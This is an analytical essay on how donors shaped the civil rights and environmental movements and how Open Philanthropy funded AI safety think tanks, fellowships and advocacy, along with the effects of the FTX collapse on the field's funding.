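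She also accepts that the shift was incomplete, since the NAACP kept lobbying Congress against lynching, though with fewer resources. Witt has since moved away from the question of who captured whom. *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (Witt, 2025) describes a "mutual remaking", in which Black organisations learned organising methods from the unions the fund supported, and the unions learned how badly white members' racism would hamper them.

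The Garland grant probably did channel the NAACP towards a different issue, but it's hard to call the result more moderate. Communist board members and their allies, including Baldwin, opposed the grant and preferred to fund groups that sought self-determination for Black people in the South. The grant's supporters thought the lawsuits would be revolutionary. *The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (2025) explains that Nathan Margold, the lawyer who drew up the litigation plan, meant to make states face the full cost of running separate and unequal schools. Mass demonstrations did give way to court cases, but the donors who wanted this were to the left of most of the country and did not want to calm the movement.

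### Who received the money after 1950

Herbert Haines's 1984 study, which covers a later period and a much larger part of the movement, traces the outside income of civil rights organisations from the 1950s to 1970. The lecture slides chart seven of these organisations, from the moderate National Urban League to the more militant Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's later book, lists the sources Haines counted as outside income: individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies, the government and other organisations.

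Haines found that the movement's total income grew, and that moderate groups' income grew as other groups became more radical. Selection would produce this pattern. The Urban League received so much more than the other six groups that the slides also chart those six separately, on a scale less than a quarter as high.

Haines concluded that the militants' activity had brought the moderates more money. His figures are better evidence of who received money than of why they received it. Civil rights became a national cause in these years, and sympathetic donors might have given more to established organisations even if the militants had not frightened them. His broad definition of income also makes it hard to isolate foundation giving. A few large government contracts with the Urban League, for example, could raise the moderates' total even if foundations gave no more than before.

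### Whether the money followed protest

In 1986, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert examined whether outside money had helped to start the civil rights movement, and whether it had then co-opted or redirected the movement. They used newspaper reports to count the movement's protests and other actions over time, and compared the timing with records of foundation grants.

Black communities had mobilised and protested before much grant money arrived, which is strong evidence against the idea that donors created the movement. Funding declined after 1973, when disruptive protest had already subsided. Most of the money went to moderate organisations, and their share grew after the mid-1960s. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the funding had steered organisations in a more moderate direction.

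However, some of their findings don't fit the social control explanation well. A few foundations gave to groups they knew to be militant, apparently to support them rather than buy them off. The grants also don't seem to have distracted the movement from the more militant agenda of Black power, so if donors were trying to tame the movement as a whole, they mostly failed.

Each account explains part of the evidence. Donors reacted to protest, as the social control and honest support accounts both predict. They preferred moderate, professional groups, which fits the social control and professional standards accounts. But the grants did not cause protest to fall, and donors funded some militants without any obvious attempt to change them. Professional standards and a simple preference for moderates explain most of this without a plan to suppress dissent. They explain the drop in funding after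 1973 less well, since professional groups still existed and needed money. Donors probably also responded to urgency, whether out of fear or sympathy.

Individual donors may still have meant to tame particular groups. Francis cites Robert Allen's 1969 book, which argued that the Ford Foundation used its grants to turn CORE from Black power towards Black capitalism. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* makes a similar argument about liberal donors' influence on SNCC, but accepts that local activists did much to drive the movement. Such cases are compatible with Jenkins and Eckert's results, because a movement can carry on after donors buy off one of its organisations.

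Organisations can become tamer without donors, which is a harder problem for any claim of channelling. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in 1977 that poor people win concessions through disruption, and that building formal organisations weakens that disruption. According to the slides, the debate that followed ended with the view that the taming effect exists, but that organisations sometimes help people win. A group that hires staff and gives up sit-ins may therefore be changing as many organisations do, and the donor who paid for the staff may only have sped up the change.

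Later quantitative work broadly supports the finding on timing. Jenkins and Abigail Halcli studied foundation grants to social movements from 1953 to 1990 and found that donors overwhelmingly reacted to protest. Minkoff (1995) separated Black protest organisations such as SNCC from advocacy organisations such as the NAACP, which use routine means to influence those in power, and found that both outside funding and the level of protest played a significant role. Donors may therefore have shaped which kinds of organisation grew, even though they did not start the movement.

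Historians of the 1960s have also found that funders and activists influenced each other. The Forge, a magazine for community organisers, makes this point by discussing Francis's article alongside *Poll Power*, Evan Faulkenbury's history of the foundation-backed drive to register Black voters in the South. Many activists wanted to register voters anyway, so a grant for that work could change a group's balance of tactics without pushing it into anything it opposed.

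### When cheaper lawsuits displace marches

The legal scholar David Pozen suggests that changes to American tax law since 1969 have pushed foundations towards litigation, by giving clearer benefits to organisations that pay for it. Witt doubts that this changes a movement's tactics much. He compares tactics to the flour and butter in a pie crust. If flour gets cheaper, a cook makes more pies rather than adding more flour to each one. Similarly, a movement that needs both lawsuits and marches can use the savings from lawsuits to fund more of both.

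His argument assumes that the tactics are complements, meaning that each works better alongside the other, and that the movement can move its money between them. A group with a grant restricted to litigation can spend more on marches only if it has other income to shift. Witt makes an exception for movements whose members disagree about which mix of tactics to use, because subsidizing one tactic then strengthens the faction that already prefers it. He thinks something like this helped nonviolent tactics to prevail over violent ones on the American left between the wars.

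AI safety seems to fit Witt's exception better than his pie analogy. Its members disagree about whether public campaigns help or harm, and most of its money comes from one funder, so extra support for research is likely to strengthen the people who prefer research. Civil rights groups had more sources of money, including churches, unions and individual members. Civil rights donors also arrived after a mass movement had formed, while the largest donor in AI safety was active for years before there was much protest. Jenkins and Eckert's finding that money didn't demobilise a movement is therefore little evidence that money can't stop one from forming.

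### Donors who build the field themselves

Tim Bartley's 2007 study of forest certification is a better guide to what donors can do at that earlier stage. Certification schemes label timber from forests that meet agreed standards, so that buyers can avoid the rest. Bartley showed that foundations built a field around certification, supporting the organisations and connections that made it a practical option, as well as choosing among existing environmental groups. Environmental groups could then join a project the donors had helped create, without being asked to give up their old methods.

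Advantages won early in this way may last. Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues found in *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* that more than half of foundation grants to American environmental groups went to the top 20 recipients. A third of those groups had been leading recipients for over five decades. Newer approaches gained some ground, with environmental justice and other alternatives receiving just over 5 per cent of grants in 2000.

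A funder's influence through field-building is harder to detect than the pressure Francis found, because a group that starts with a donor's money has no earlier agenda to compare with its later one. Much of AI safety grew this way, through fellowships and training programmes that prepared people for research and policy jobs. The clearest evidence would be the funder's early plans, which would show what kind of field it wanted to build and what it hoped to avoid.

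## Open Philanthropy's reasons for avoiding public alarm about AI

Open Philanthropy's published early plans for AI safety show what kind of field it hoped to build and what it hoped to avoid. In 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority and warned that publicity about the dangers could backfire. Senior staff wrote about tactics again several times over the next nine years, but as individuals. In 2024, Open Philanthropy stated that it had no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff often disagreed. The case against mass advocacy is therefore spread across several texts by a few people, whose views changed.

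### The 2016 essay

Karnofsky saw at least a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected AI to do more good than harm, but thought misuse or an accident could cause a global catastrophe.

He feared that publicizing the risks could lead to crude or inaccurate media coverage, which he thought had already happened to some degree. That coverage could then lead to "premature and/or counterproductive regulation". AI researchers who opposed such regulation might become hostile to any discussion of the risks, and the field needed their help with the technical problems.

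In 2016, Karnofsky thought regulation would probably be unhelpful because the AI systems of the day posed few risks and did a lot of good, and because rules might drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that people given grants to think about the misuse of AI would want as much attention as possible for their subject, which would make early regulation more likely.

This argument was about timing and depended on AI still being fairly harmless. Karnofsky did not want the funder's grantees to stay silent. He thought exaggerated publicity had already made early regulation a real possibility, so he was interested in funding institutions that could offer credible public analysis of whether and when governments should act, even if their analysts argued against regulation for the foreseeable future.

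Later in the essay he set out principles for the funder's staff, who would keep AI's benefits in mind, rely heavily on technical experts, take a lot of advice before making large commitments, and prefer projects that would be useful however AI developed. He again mentioned publicity among his reservations, and hoped to raise interest in the risks "without causing people to view AI as more threatening than positive". He planned four main kinds of grant: support for existing organisations, technical research, independent policy analysis, and programmes such as fellowships to train more experts. He was open to other opportunities but did not mention campaigning.

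Karnofsky also endorsed "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts many failures for the chance of a few very large successes. A campaign with a small chance of winning could easily qualify. But he objected to publicity because it might do harm, so a failed campaign could leave the field worse off than no campaign.

### How the reasoning changed

Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the funder's work on AI governance and policy, gave another reason in *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). He described "sign uncertainty", or not knowing whether achieving a goal would be good or bad. For example, tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

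Funders should value a law less when they are unsure whether it would help or backfire. Suppose a law would do 100 units of good if it helped and 100 units of harm if it backfired. A funder certain that it would help should value its passage at 100. At 60 per cent confidence, the value falls to 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, and at 51 per cent it falls to 2. The funder may then do better with a less ambitious project whose effects it understands.

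Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that the funder responded to this uncertainty by supporting academic research, new institutions and training. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), Muehlhauser also cited uncertainty to explain why most of the funding had gone to developing talent and basic knowledge instead of advocacy for specific measures. But by then he thought that leading AI companies needed substantial regulation, and that the funder's grantees criticised them too rarely.

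In a later entry in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He wanted people who expected superintelligence to kill everyone to argue their case "loudly and repeatedly", but he thought argument would have limited effect while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. He credited most concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples of this progress included American export controls on chips, AI companies' safety policies and the EU's draft code of practice for AI developers.

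Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and was working at Anthropic when he recorded 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* in July 2025. He recommended "well-scoped object-level work", meaning projects with a clear goal and a way to tell whether they have succeeded. For example, a researcher might try to stop a model from cheating on programming tasks and then measure whether it cheats less.

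He doubted that more public discussion would add much. He suspected that people in AI safety sometimes celebrate when others agree with them even though the risk has not fallen. He expected any big change in political will to come from new scientific evidence or a serious incident, rather than from anything people said or wrote. But he thought that people who try to alarm the public to win strict international regulation were doing good, and he hoped they would succeed. He considered some of them ineffective, but thought public fear could also help win more modest measures.

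Karnofsky was also open to outside pressure on AI companies, as long as campaigners asked for measures that were cheap for the companies and made a real difference to safety. He took this idea from farm animal campaigns that Open Philanthropy had supported. AI companies are probably better prepared to ignore protests than food companies are, so he put more hope in press coverage that would affect where talented researchers chose to work.

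In 2016 he had seen public alarm mainly as a danger, but by 2025 he mostly thought that extra effort would achieve little. That is a much weaker objection, because a funder with money to spare can reasonably try something with uncertain returns.

### The premises after 2022

The staff's reasoning amounts to five premises. They stated some of them directly, while others are assumptions that the argument needs.

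| Premise | Basis in the staff's statements |
|---|---|
| Attention distorts the message | Karnofsky stated this in 2016 |
| Bad early rules are hard to undo | Karnofsky's 2016 argument assumes this, since a rule that governments could quickly repeal would do less damage |
| Experts' credibility is scarce and easily lost | Karnofsky feared hostility from researchers in 2016, and raised credibility directly in 2025 |
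| Good policies are not yet known | Muehlhauser argued this in 2020 |
| Protest is hard to evaluate | Karnofsky's preference in 2025 for work with a measurable result suggests this |

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 put AI at the centre of public debate without any campaign by Open Philanthropy. Events since then provide a partial test of each premise.

One of Open Philanthropy's reasons for avoiding public alarm was that attention distorts the message. Some of the attention conveyed the message fairly accurately. Berger and Oehlsen point out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called for the risk of AI catastrophe to be treated as a global priority, on a par with avoiding nuclear war. But in 2024 lukeprog complained of growing misconceptions about Open Philanthropy itself, including in media coverage of policy. Neither example shows what the public came to believe,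 which would require comparing news coverage, opinion polls and researchers' own views.

Open Philanthropy could no longer limit public attention to AI by staying out of the debate, so its remaining choice was whether to help well-informed people join it. Karnofsky had made a similar argument in 2016, when he wanted credible analysts to respond to exaggerated publicity. After 2022, the same reasoning supported careful public advocacy. Berger and Oehlsen now list broad public awareness and good journalism among the work they value.

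**Bad early rules are hard to undo.** The United States did not get the excessive regulation that Karnofsky feared. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that the regulatory environment was "very disappointing" for people who wanted rules against catastrophic risks. The European Union did pass a broad AI Act, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Open Philanthropy's caution may have helped to prevent a backlash, but the effect was probably small because public attention grew so much without its help.

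At least one early measure also proved easy to undo. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. An executive order is much easier to cancel than a law, so this is only weak evidence against the premise. The case for calling action "premature" has weakened more. Karnofsky's original argument assumed AI systems that posed few risks, but Berger and Oehlsen report that in February 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic warned that their models were close to being able to help someone design biological weapons.

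**Experts' credibility is scarce and easily lost.** Karnofsky already had some evidence on this in 2016. His team had asked to talk with 35 AI researchers, spoken with 25, and met fewer strong sceptics than it expected. A few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably understates the hostility. Public attention after 2022 did not turn leading scientists as a group against AI safety, and two of the most prominent, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, moved their own work towards it.

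Opposition grew, but Berger and Oehlsen attribute it to AI's rising economic importance rather than to alarmist campaigns. Working quietly did not protect the field from David Sacks, who attacked it over grants that had mostly paid for research and training.

The best argument for this premise applies to people who negotiate with officials. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had campaigned for an AI licensing system, the campaign would have failed and badly damaged the company's credibility. A protest group has less of this credibility to lose, but if it shares a funder with a policy institute, officials may also hold its behaviour against the institute. A dominant funder therefore has more reason for caution than a small one.

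By 2025, Open Philanthropy staff had partly abandoned the premise that good policies were not yet known. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that there were already many policies governments could and should use to reduce catastrophic risks. They valued proposals such as California's SB 53 and a bipartisan bill in Congress, which would both require large AI developers to adopt safety practices. They were still substantially uncertain about how particular policies would work out, but a campaign for one of these bills would at least have had a goal that the funder liked.

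Uncertainty about whether an action will help or harm is also a poor reason to prefer research if it applies to research too. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky argued that even work to make AI systems safer could backfire by creating a false sense of security or by helping someone seize power. He put the chance that any AI project does good in the very long run only slightly above half. A defender of the funder could answer that researchers can change direction as they learn more, while a law commits a whole country. The argument would then depend on laws being hard to undo, a premise Karnofsky never defended.

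The difficulty of evaluating protest can't explain Open Philanthropy's early choices, because the work it did fund was just as hard to judge. Karnofsky recalled that in those years Open Philanthropy had little idea how its AI safety work was going. It often couldn't tell even who had joined the field because of its community-building, or whether their joining was a good thing.

The premise has become more persuasive as technical research has become easier to test. Even so, a campaign with a specific demand can be evaluated to some extent by whether the company makes the promise it seeks, though it is harder to tell whether the company would have made that promise anyway. Karnofsky also pointed out, while discussing whether AI could manipulate people, that attempts to change votes usually have tiny effects. This is a reason to expect little from mass advertising, but it is less relevant to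 campaigns that press politicians to act on something most voters already want.

The funder's best remaining argument is that the same money achieves more through research and quiet policy work than through campaigns. Muehlhauser's list of behind-the-scenes achievements supports this only weakly. Berger and Oehlsen say that governments began to prioritise competition in AI after ChatGPT appeared, so wider attention may also have helped officials take up what the experts had prepared. Muehlhauser accepted that public argument may be necessary. Neither he nor Karnofsky measured how much an extra dollar would achieve through each approach.

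### Stated reasons and suspected ones

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says Open Philanthropy refused to fund her "for political reasons", which could mean party politics, fear of upsetting officials or a dislike of protest. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have publicly explained the decision.

Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that most guesses he had seen about the reasons for refusals were wrong, and that staff often turned down good projects because another funder suited them better or because staff had other priorities that quarter. This is a reason to treat Elmore's explanation with caution, but it does not refute it, because Muehlhauser did not discuss individual cases. Funders have obvious reasons to avoid doing so.

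Karnofsky set out his worries about publicity in the 2016 essay, years before PauseAI existed, so he cannot have invented them to justify refusing to fund it. Those worries would lead even a funder with no hidden motive to turn down a group that campaigns in public for one specific policy. The staff's published arguments about publicity also predate Anthropic, which some critics suspect the funder was protecting.

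Staff did acknowledge that Good Ventures had told them it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser confirmed this only after a commenter asked, and added that his team recommended such projects to other donors and had found few good ones. This limit concerned party politics rather than protest, but it shows that the donors could rule out work their advisers were willing to support.

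Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which supports work on AI risk, replied that this made the staff's opinions less important than those of Good Ventures. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, particularly for his own team. Even if the share were somewhat lower, the staff's essays would not fully explain why a campaign group failed to get money.

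### Wanting a pause without funding a campaign for one

Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (October 2023) that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He saw a more than 10 per cent risk that transformative AI would arrive within a few years, too soon for adequate protection. He was less sure about a partial pause, and supported responsible scaling policies as a compromise with people who saw the risks differently. Under these policies, an AI company commits to having certain safeguards in place before its models become dangerous in specified ways.

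Muehlhauser's beliefs were also close to the campaigners'. In his later entry as lukeprog, he recalled thinking since 2010 that superintelligence would probably kill or disempower everyone if anyone built it in anything like current conditions. He was less certain once he took other people's views into account. The people who shaped the funder's AI programme therefore preferred quiet work even though they did not think the danger was small.

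A grantmaker could want a pause but refuse to fund a campaign for one because they think it would fail or discredit other efforts. Karnofsky argued in 2025 that a single cautious company would achieve little by stopping, because many people in the AI industry do not want to slow down. But this makes government action more important, and he agreed that the risk could not become really low without it. If governments lacked the political will to act, a few small grants would have been a cheap way to test whether campaigns could build it. The staff's published arguments give no strong reason against such a test.

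Timing explains part of the gap. Karnofsky thought in 2016 that AI regulation would be premature, so the early grants matched his beliefs at the time. He made his remark about a pause seven years later, in a personal capacity, and when he left in 2024 he said he was no longer much involved in grantmaking. Though the remark is good evidence of his own views, it is weak evidence of what the people choosing grants believed when he made it.

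It does show that a grantmaker's refusal to fund a campaign is weak evidence that it opposes the campaign's aims. A group that softened its demand for a pause in the hope of winning a grant may have given up a position that some of the funder's staff shared. Those staff may have objected to the group's methods instead.

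## What Open Philanthropy funded in Washington, and its later advocacy grants

While its staff worried about publicity, Open Philanthropy spent heavily on expert advice for the US government. Between 2019 and 2025 it recommended more than $150 million for policy institutes and for fellowships that place technical specialists in government offices. Its grants for advocacy groups and public communication came later and were much smaller.

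### Think tanks

The first large grant, in January 2019, launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the amount as $55 million over five years. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. His team included a former senior CIA analyst, a former federal judge and Helen Toner, who had advised policymakers for Open Philanthropy.

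CSET was meant to be nonpartisan, but Open Philanthropy hoped it would persuade national security officials to care less about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race. Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and so bring on premature regulation. It was reassured that the team shared its caution, and this helped it decide which experts to fund.

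CSET received another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, bringing its total to $101.9 million. CSET reported the last grant as $42 million and expected it to cover the centre's costs through 2025.

Matheny went on to work in the White House and then became president of RAND, a large research organisation that advises the US government. Open Philanthropy funded his work there. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes an April 2023 gift of $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, which he used to start a policy training programme and a research fund. In October he received another $10.5 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China as additional uses.

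The next year he put $6 million into RAND's own centre for technology and security, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. Two gifts of $2.5 million, described in Good Ventures' notices of April 2024 and May 2025, went mostly to the same programmes as before. These five gifts total $27 million, and there was at least one more, in July 2024.

Open Philanthropy also funded institutes that work only on AI. The largest such grant covered here went to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which studies technical standards, controls on computing power and international agreements. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* gives the amount as $11.5 million over two years.

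### How a fellowship works

Unlike a think tank, which advises officials from outside, a fellowship can place an adviser on an official's staff. Open Philanthropy at first ran its own fellowship. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* describes $2.9 million in funding for one year's fellows, who received training and mentoring and then a full-time placement in AI or biosecurity policy. The money went to the fellows and to some of their host organisations.

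Open Philanthropy was also the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which does similar work on a larger scale. Horizon finds people with technical knowledge, mostly in AI and biotechnology, teaches them how policy works, and helps them find placements of one or two years. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* lists hosts including Senate offices, congressional committees, the Department of Defense, and think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to tax data in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

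According to Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*, fellows who started in 2026 could expect $113,000 a year, plus $15,000 for health care and $3,000 for professional development. That is about $131,000 a year per fellow, before training costs. Each fellowship gives an office that couldn't afford an AI specialist one who works there every day. The $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on federal lobbying in 2025 would pay for little more than two fellows for a year.

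What these people may advocate depends on where they work. CSET and RAND must observe the usual limits on charities, but they can publish policy proposals and explain them to officials. A fellow in a Senate office can help write a bill, but only one the senator wants. Horizon's donors therefore have most influence over who enters the programme and what the training covers, and much less over what a fellow later recommends.

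Little of this looks like channelling. Matheny chose how to spend the RAND gifts, and most of the money for CSET's later years was general support. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". Open Philanthropy mostly found people whose judgement it trusted and gave them discretion. But the grant created CSET, so there was no earlier agenda for a donor to change. Like the foundations that built up forest certification, Open Philanthropy exerted its influence by deciding what kind of organisation would exist.

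### Communications and advocacy from 2023

The first communications grants were small and centred on experts. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — AI Safety Communications Centre* describes a $288,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in August 2023 for a centre that puts journalists in touch with AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy also gave the group Sage $550,000 for AI Digest, a website that shows the public what AI systems can do.

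The funder later invited such projects openly. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* asks for books, newsletters, podcasts and videos, including ones for new audiences. It suggests, for example, a documentary series on whether powerful AI might deceive its makers, with thoughtful cases for and against. Open Philanthropy had once feared that the media would exaggerate this subject. The series would inform viewers about it without organising them to put pressure on anyone.

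By the end of 2025, the funder was advertising for a programme officer to build the "strategic communications capacity" of AI governance (Klemin, 2025, in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*).

Funding advocacy groups was a bigger departure. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* announces $3 million over two years for a "nonprofit advocacy organization". Its *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* describes a grant of the same amount over the same period to a similarly named group for issue promotion, policy research and education. The two groups appear to follow a common American arrangement in which a charity handles research and education while a sister 501(c)(4) lobbies. Open Philanthropy also recommended $2.3 million over two years for Global Shield, which advocates policies against global catastrophes.

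Some support for advocacy grew, but Open Philanthropy ended its support for the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant* describes a final $423,500 for the think tank's research and advocacy on AI safety. This is consistent with Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some right-of-centre advocacy, though the grant description doesn't give a reason for ending support.

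In 2026 Coefficient Giving also expanded its own presence in Washington. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it had hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work there. GovAI, one of its main grantees, also announced plans for a larger staff in the capital in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Grassroots groups are much harder to find. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects, which closed in January 2026, listed six subjects: technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. It described nearly all of them as work to develop and vet ideas, and it neither listed nor excluded public campaigning. A campaign group could have applied under "other projects", but the funder warned that applications in that category were less likely to succeed.

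A protest organiser might reasonably have read this and not applied, which would leave no trace in the funder's records.

### The foundation, the Action Fund and personal gifts

The $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation came mostly or entirely through the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a separate body that funds advocacy and political campaigns. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, which reproduces the fund's tax data, lists a payment of $2,948,728 to the group in fiscal 2025. It lists 29 grants for that year, worth $16.8 million. About $3.8 million (23 per cent) went to organisations working on AI, with more than three-quarters of that going to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

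The rest of the AI money went to various projects, including policy research, a cybersecurity training camp and $100,000 of work to improve public understanding of AI safety. None of the 29 grants went to an AI protest group. The Action Fund's largest grant that year, $6.4 million, was for criminal justice, and the fund has also paid for housing campaigns, so its donors were willing to fund politics.

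Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna can also give personally. Forbes India reported in late 2025 that most of their giving went through Good Ventures and donor-advised funds, and that the funder's staff recommended almost all the grants. Good Ventures then held about $10 billion, and Moskovitz had another $11 billion of his own. A gift from either of them to a candidate or PAC should appear in election records under the donor's name. A personal gift to a 501(c)(4) might not appear anywhere, because such groups do not have to publish their donors' names.

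Donor-advised funds create a similar gap. In 2024 Horizon received $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable. Both manage accounts for many donors, so the couple might have supplied anywhere from none to all of the $10.9 million.

Moskovitz or Tuna could therefore have paid for a protest or a campaign privately without it appearing in the public record. The record also doesn't show what they or their advisers turned down, apart from rejections that applicants such as Holly Elmore have described.

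### What the grants achieved

The best-documented results are the institutions and the people who work in them. CSET went from a proposal to an established think tank, and RAND gained a policy training programme. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had completed Horizon's programme was still in policy or public service. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, so it isn't neutral, but a retention rate is fairly easy to check.

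The rate is a poor measure of what the fellowship changed, because Horizon's applicants already wanted to work in policy and some would have done so without it. It also doesn't show that the fellows altered any law. Muehlhauser credited quiet work with several policy successes, but he didn't trace them to particular grants. Better evidence would come from comparing offices that had a fellow with similar offices that didn't, or from asking officials which advice they had used.

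Staff at the Center for AI Policy thought that funders had underfunded advocacy in favour of research. The grants above are consistent with that view, but they don't show that funding research took money away from campaigns. Open Philanthropy founded CSET years before PauseAI existed. Without its Washington programme, Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the money on other research or other causes, given what its staff had written about publicity.

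Competition for people is more plausible. A young specialist worried about AI can earn a good salary in a Senate office, while a volunteer campaign can pay little or nothing. Someone who hopes to work in government later also has a reason to stay away from protests now. Nobody appears to have measured either effect. Horizon could help by following up with the applicants it narrowly rejected to see whether any turned to campaigning.

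The table compares grants to policy institutes and fellowships with later grants for advocacy and communications. It leaves out smaller and unpublished grants.

| Recipient | Work | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Think tank | 101.9 |
| RAND | Research and policy training | 27.0 |
| Horizon | Fellowships | 11.8 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Think tank | 11.5 |
| Open Philanthropy's own fellowship | Fellowships | 2.9 |
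| **Policy institutes and fellowships** | | **155.1** |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Advocacy | 3.0 |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | Issue promotion, research, education | 3.0 |
| Global Shield | Policy advocacy | 2.3 |
| Sage | Public explainers | 0.6 |
| AI Safety Communications Centre | Help for journalists | 0.3 |
| **Advocacy and communications** | | **9.2** |

The second group received about six cents for every dollar that went to the first. The later grants were still a change for Open Philanthropy, which had once regarded early regulation as a danger. But professional advocates who meet congressional staff are doing inside work, so the funder kept its old preference while supporting a new kind of professional and some public education. None of the published grants described here paid for marches or for organising volunteers.

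The funder's growth in 2026 hasn't obviously changed this. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion that year to technical safety, security and training for the field, not counting biosecurity. The four recipients whose grant sizes it disclosed were Resolution, Redwood Research, Epoch AI and a planned institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Together they were to receive more than $300 million, all for research, data or recruiting researchers.

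Limited staff time may be part of the explanation, along with any dislike of protest. Time was Coefficient Giving's main constraint, and a small grant can take nearly as much work as a large one. Its call for governance projects suggested that other funders should ideally support projects that needed less than $200,000 a year. Many volunteer groups are that small, so a rule meant to save time would exclude them even if the staff did not object to their methods.

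## The collapse of FTX and donors' concern for their reputation

For much of 2022, two very large donors were interested in AI safety, Open Philanthropy and Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and paid for a new fund devoted to humanity's long-term future. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. People in the field sometimes blame the collapse for donors' caution since then, but this combines two separate effects. The field lost its second large source of money, and donors may also have become afraid of being associated with a scandal.

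### The Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. About $20 million of this went to AI, which is half of what the whole field spent in 2019, by one estimate.

The fund relied heavily on regranting, in which a donor gives other people money to distribute. More than 100 regrantors had budgets between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. The fund's staff checked their proposals mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. Regrantors chose the recipients of about $11 million of the $20 million for AI. People with an unusual project could therefore get money by convincing one regrantor, as long as the staff found no serious objection.

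The fund also gave to other grantmakers. Fortune (2022) reported a $15 million grant to Longview Philanthropy, which had listed the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, as an adviser.

The FTX Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022. In an open letter quoted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), they said they expected the fund to break many of its commitments to grantees.

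To repay FTX's creditors, its new managers then demanded that groups return the money they had received. Molly writes in *FTX Examiner Report* that the managers' lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. They collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. Many people and groups that had received less than $50,000 also got letters asking for the money back.

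Effective Ventures, the legal parent of several effective altruism organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, made one of the biggest repayments. According to its *EV updates*, it paid back $26,786,503, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. If the $70 million includes this payment, it makes up 38 per cent of the total.

AI safety groups were among the targets. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) describes the managers' request to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, which had received at least $6.5 million. Lightcone Infrastructure had received about $4 million and had spent or committed nearly all of it before FTX failed. Lightcone says that FTX rejected its settlement offer and that Open Philanthropy declined to contribute towards repayment.

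These groups had good reason to become more careful about whose money they took. Effective Ventures began checking donors more rigorously and decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, so that problems at one would be less likely to affect the others.

### The loss of a second funder

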